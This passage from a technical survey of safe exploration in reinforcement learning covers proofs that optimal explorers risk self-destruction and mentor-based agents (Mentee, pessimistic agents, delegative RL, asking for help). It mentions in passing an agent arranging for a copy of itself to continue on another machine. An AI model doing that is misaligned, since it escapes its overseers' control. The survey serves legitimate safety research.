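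The paper applies this directly to the robot's value in ν, but if the robot acts at random, the argument needs one more step. The robot's value in ν can exceed its value in μ by at most the probability that it will ever complete the fifth drive. This probability tends to zero on histories where the robot never completes that drive. Its value in ν would therefore also stay below 1, and the gap would not vanish. This contradicts strong optimality, so with probability one there are only finitely many critical moments.

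The rest of the argument is by induction on the length of the drive. If the robot completed a one-step drive only four times, every later visit to the top of the stairs would be critical, and there are infinitely many visits. For a three-step drive, the result for shorter drives shows that the robot completes the first two steps infinitely often. If it completed all three steps only four times, each later completion of the first two would end in a critical moment. The same argument rules out every other finite number of drives.

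For weakly optimal agents, the lemma covers only contexts that make up a positive share of all steps in the long run, because the average gap can still vanish if the share of steps with neglected opportunities shrinks to zero.

One author wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent has to resolve such questions.

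### Destroyed or incapacitated

An event E is accessible infinitely often if some context occurs infinitely often and, for some computable policy, number of steps k and probability ε > 0, following the policy for k steps from that context always causes E with probability at least ε. Otherwise, Cohen and colleagues say that E becomes inaccessible. They prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the No Heaven assumption holds, then with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

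The last step of the proof is the earlier argument about repeated attempts. If E stays accessible, the agent follows the relevant policy for k steps infinitely often, by the Try Everything lemma. After n runs that don't overlap,

P(E has not happened) ≤ (1 − ε)^n → 0

With ε = 0.01, this is 37% after 100 runs and 0.004% after 1,000.

A recurring warning of danger is a context, so the lemma implies that the agent continues its run after such a warning infinitely often. The agent therefore cannot escape by breaking off a run whenever a percept warns it of danger.

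If E is the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state "incapacitated". They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. Neither definition fits every case, since an agent might have arranged for a copy of itself to continue on another machine. The theorem holds for any definition.

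Inaccessibility covers more than physical incapacity. Suppose the robot's n-th chance to destroy itself succeeds with probability 1/n. This probability eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0, so destruction may count as inaccessible, even though a robot that took every chance would destroy itself with probability one if the chances were independent. A robot that made its surroundings permanently safe would also count as incapacitated, provided no plan of fixed length could undo the change. Cohen and colleagues accept that "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program, which was never able to destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a huge amount of capacity to lose this ability, since even a pen gives a person the means to do it.

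Cohen and colleagues note that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even without the No Heaven assumption. AIQI does too, because it takes random actions at a constant rate and so has a fixed chance of carrying out any given plan whenever a context recurs.

The result depends more on the class of environments, because the proof requires the agent to succeed in the imitation environment. In a small class of bandits, an agent can be asymptotically optimal without ever trying an arm that isn't the best in any of them. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they don't need to explore so exhaustively. A coauthor replied that people are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

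The theorem also gives no timescale. The runs may be so far apart that the agent survives for any realistic lifetime, but then it has little chance to learn where they lead.

### Whether the result favours Bayes-optimality

Cohen and colleagues suggest more work on the "parenting" of artificial agents. When a reader asked why they didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimality, a coauthor pointed out that a Bayes-optimal agent depends heavily on its prior.

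The coauthor's reply did not defend asymptotic optimality. He wrote that a Bayes-optimal agent strikes a better balance between learning and safety, but not necessarily the right one. With the two doors, for example, it simply picks the one its prior favours. He thought parents could help such an agent by guiding it towards situations where learning and safety conflict less. The paper compares this to childhood, when parents try to make sure a child can break an arm but not a neck.

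Another reader argued that some exploration is safe without supervision. People try unfamiliar foods they might not like because they are confident that the food won't poison them. An agent could likewise explore only where its model rules out permanent harm. Such an agent would not be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and its safety would depend on the model being right about what is harmless.

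### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent named Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. The mentor may be a human or another agent, and need not be close to optimal. When the mentor isn't acting, Mentee takes the Bayes-optimal action.

Mentee starts with one prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Both have finite entropy and include the truth. Its probability of deferring to the mentor resembles Inq's exploration probability:

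β = Σ_m Σ_{k<m} 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{1, (η/m) · G_{m,k}}

G_{m,k} is the information that Mentee expected k steps ago to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps. It includes information about the environment and the mentor's policy. The constant η controls how readily Mentee defers. With η = 0.1, if one step by the mentor is expected to yield 2 bits, the term for m = 1 adds 1/2 · 0.2 = 0.1 to the probability of deferring.

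For bounded horizons, Cohen and colleagues prove that β tends to zero with probability one and that Mentee's value at least matches the mentor's in the limit. As with Inq, the finite entropy of the priors limits the total information gain, so exploration fades and Mentee's predictions become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's. Mentee chooses the policy with the highest estimated value, so it could keep falling short of the mentor by a fixed amount only if its value estimate for one of these policies stayed wrong.

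Mentee can also do better than the mentor, unlike an agent that only imitates. But the guarantee compares Mentee's value with the mentor's from the history Mentee has reached. It therefore still holds if a Bayes-optimal action leads Mentee into a trap, since the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes poorly.

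The trap experiments tested Mentee in 10-by-10 mazes like the earlier ones, except that each tile held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap got −30 at every later step, while each reward from the dispenser was worth 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The agents again looked six steps ahead, but simulated 1,200 futures per decision, twice as many as before.

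Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Its deferral rate fell slowly, and it was sometimes slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor led it away.

The comparison did not include a purely Bayes-optimal agent, so it doesn't show whether ordinary caution would have been enough. Mentee was also the only agent that had help from a mentor who knew every trap.

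### A pessimistic agent with mentors

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, add protection for the steps at which the agent acts by itself. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards from familiar behaviour, it has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. With L = 99, an agent that expects 0.9 per step from familiar behaviour will try a new plan only if it believes the plan has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of yielding −99 per step forever, even if the plan would otherwise yield 1 per step.

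A mentor takes over when the agent's best expected value falls to −1 or below. The mentor also takes over at random, with probability t^{−1/3} at step t, and then acts for ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps. At step one million, with γ = 0.9, these random periods last 23 steps and take up about a fifth of the agent's time. By step 10^12, they take up less than 0.5%.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps at which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^{2/3}, where T is the total number of steps. Mentee's guarantee has no such rate. Ebtekar and Cohen's result also compares the agent with its best mentor starting from the agent's own history.

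Their safety theorem covers events that a short program can recognize. If such an event has never happened, the agent's own reward-maximizing policy will not be the first to cause it, though a mentor could be. The agent therefore avoids new kinds of disaster that have a simple description, provided the mentors avoid them too. Mentors only have to know a safe action, which is easier than recognizing a dangerous one when the agent is about to take it.

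### Regret that counts traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains a stronger guarantee in a smaller class of environments. It bounds regret from the first step, so regret includes all the value lost by entering a trap. The agent can delegate any action to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some ε > 0 in every state.

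The agent considers finitely many hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It uses Thompson sampling, but checks every action before taking it. If every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state, the action is safe. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses whose posterior weight becomes very small, because a single unlikely hypothesis could keep it delegating.

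In the two-door example, the advisor would choose only the left door under one hypothesis and only the right door under the other. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates, sees which door the advisor takes, and reaches heaven.

As γ approaches 1, the effective time horizon grows like 1/(1−γ), total regret grows at most like (1−γ)^{−3/4}, and the number of delegations grows like (1−γ)^{−1/4}. Ignoring constants, an agent with a horizon of 100 million steps would lose a million units of reward, or 1%, and delegate about 100 times. The constants grow steeply with the number of hypotheses. Always delegating would not achieve this regret bound, because the advisor may choose at random among safe actions and never improve.

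Kosoy requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and an agent tuned to its discount factor in advance. With finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues consider infinitely many states, on the grounds that an agent in the real world never sees exactly the same state twice.

Transferring advice between states relies on local generalization, the assumption that copying what the mentor did in a similar state can change the probabilities of what happens next by at most L times the distance between the two states. For example, spots measuring 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

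At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks a mentor what to do, and it learns to predict the mentor's actions from the answers. Before it acts on a prediction, it checks whether it has recorded the mentor taking the same action in a nearby state. If not, it asks the mentor and follows the answer. A wrong prediction can do only limited harm, because the agent copies an action that the mentor considered right in a similar state.

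Suppose states have two dimensions and the agent runs for a million steps. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the agent asks 100,000 random questions and makes about 10 wrong predictions. It treats states as similar if they are within 0.01 of each other, so these errors add at most 0.1·L to the risk of ruin. Ruin loses the agent at most a million units of reward, so the regret is at most about 100,000·L.

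In n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow like T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}, again up to logarithmic factors. The regret compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same state, so an agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven has a regret of nearly T. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had shown how an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor questions, but did not cover reward.

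Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one can only be expected to match its mentor, because it learns nothing from rewards. It must also observe the full state and measure distances between states perfectly, and its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the formula gives more than 500,000 questions.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain for a safe reward of 0. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. A cautious agent achieves sublinear regret if its inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, because it can experiment close to what it already knows. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely learn when acting is better than abstaining, and sublinear regret is again impossible.
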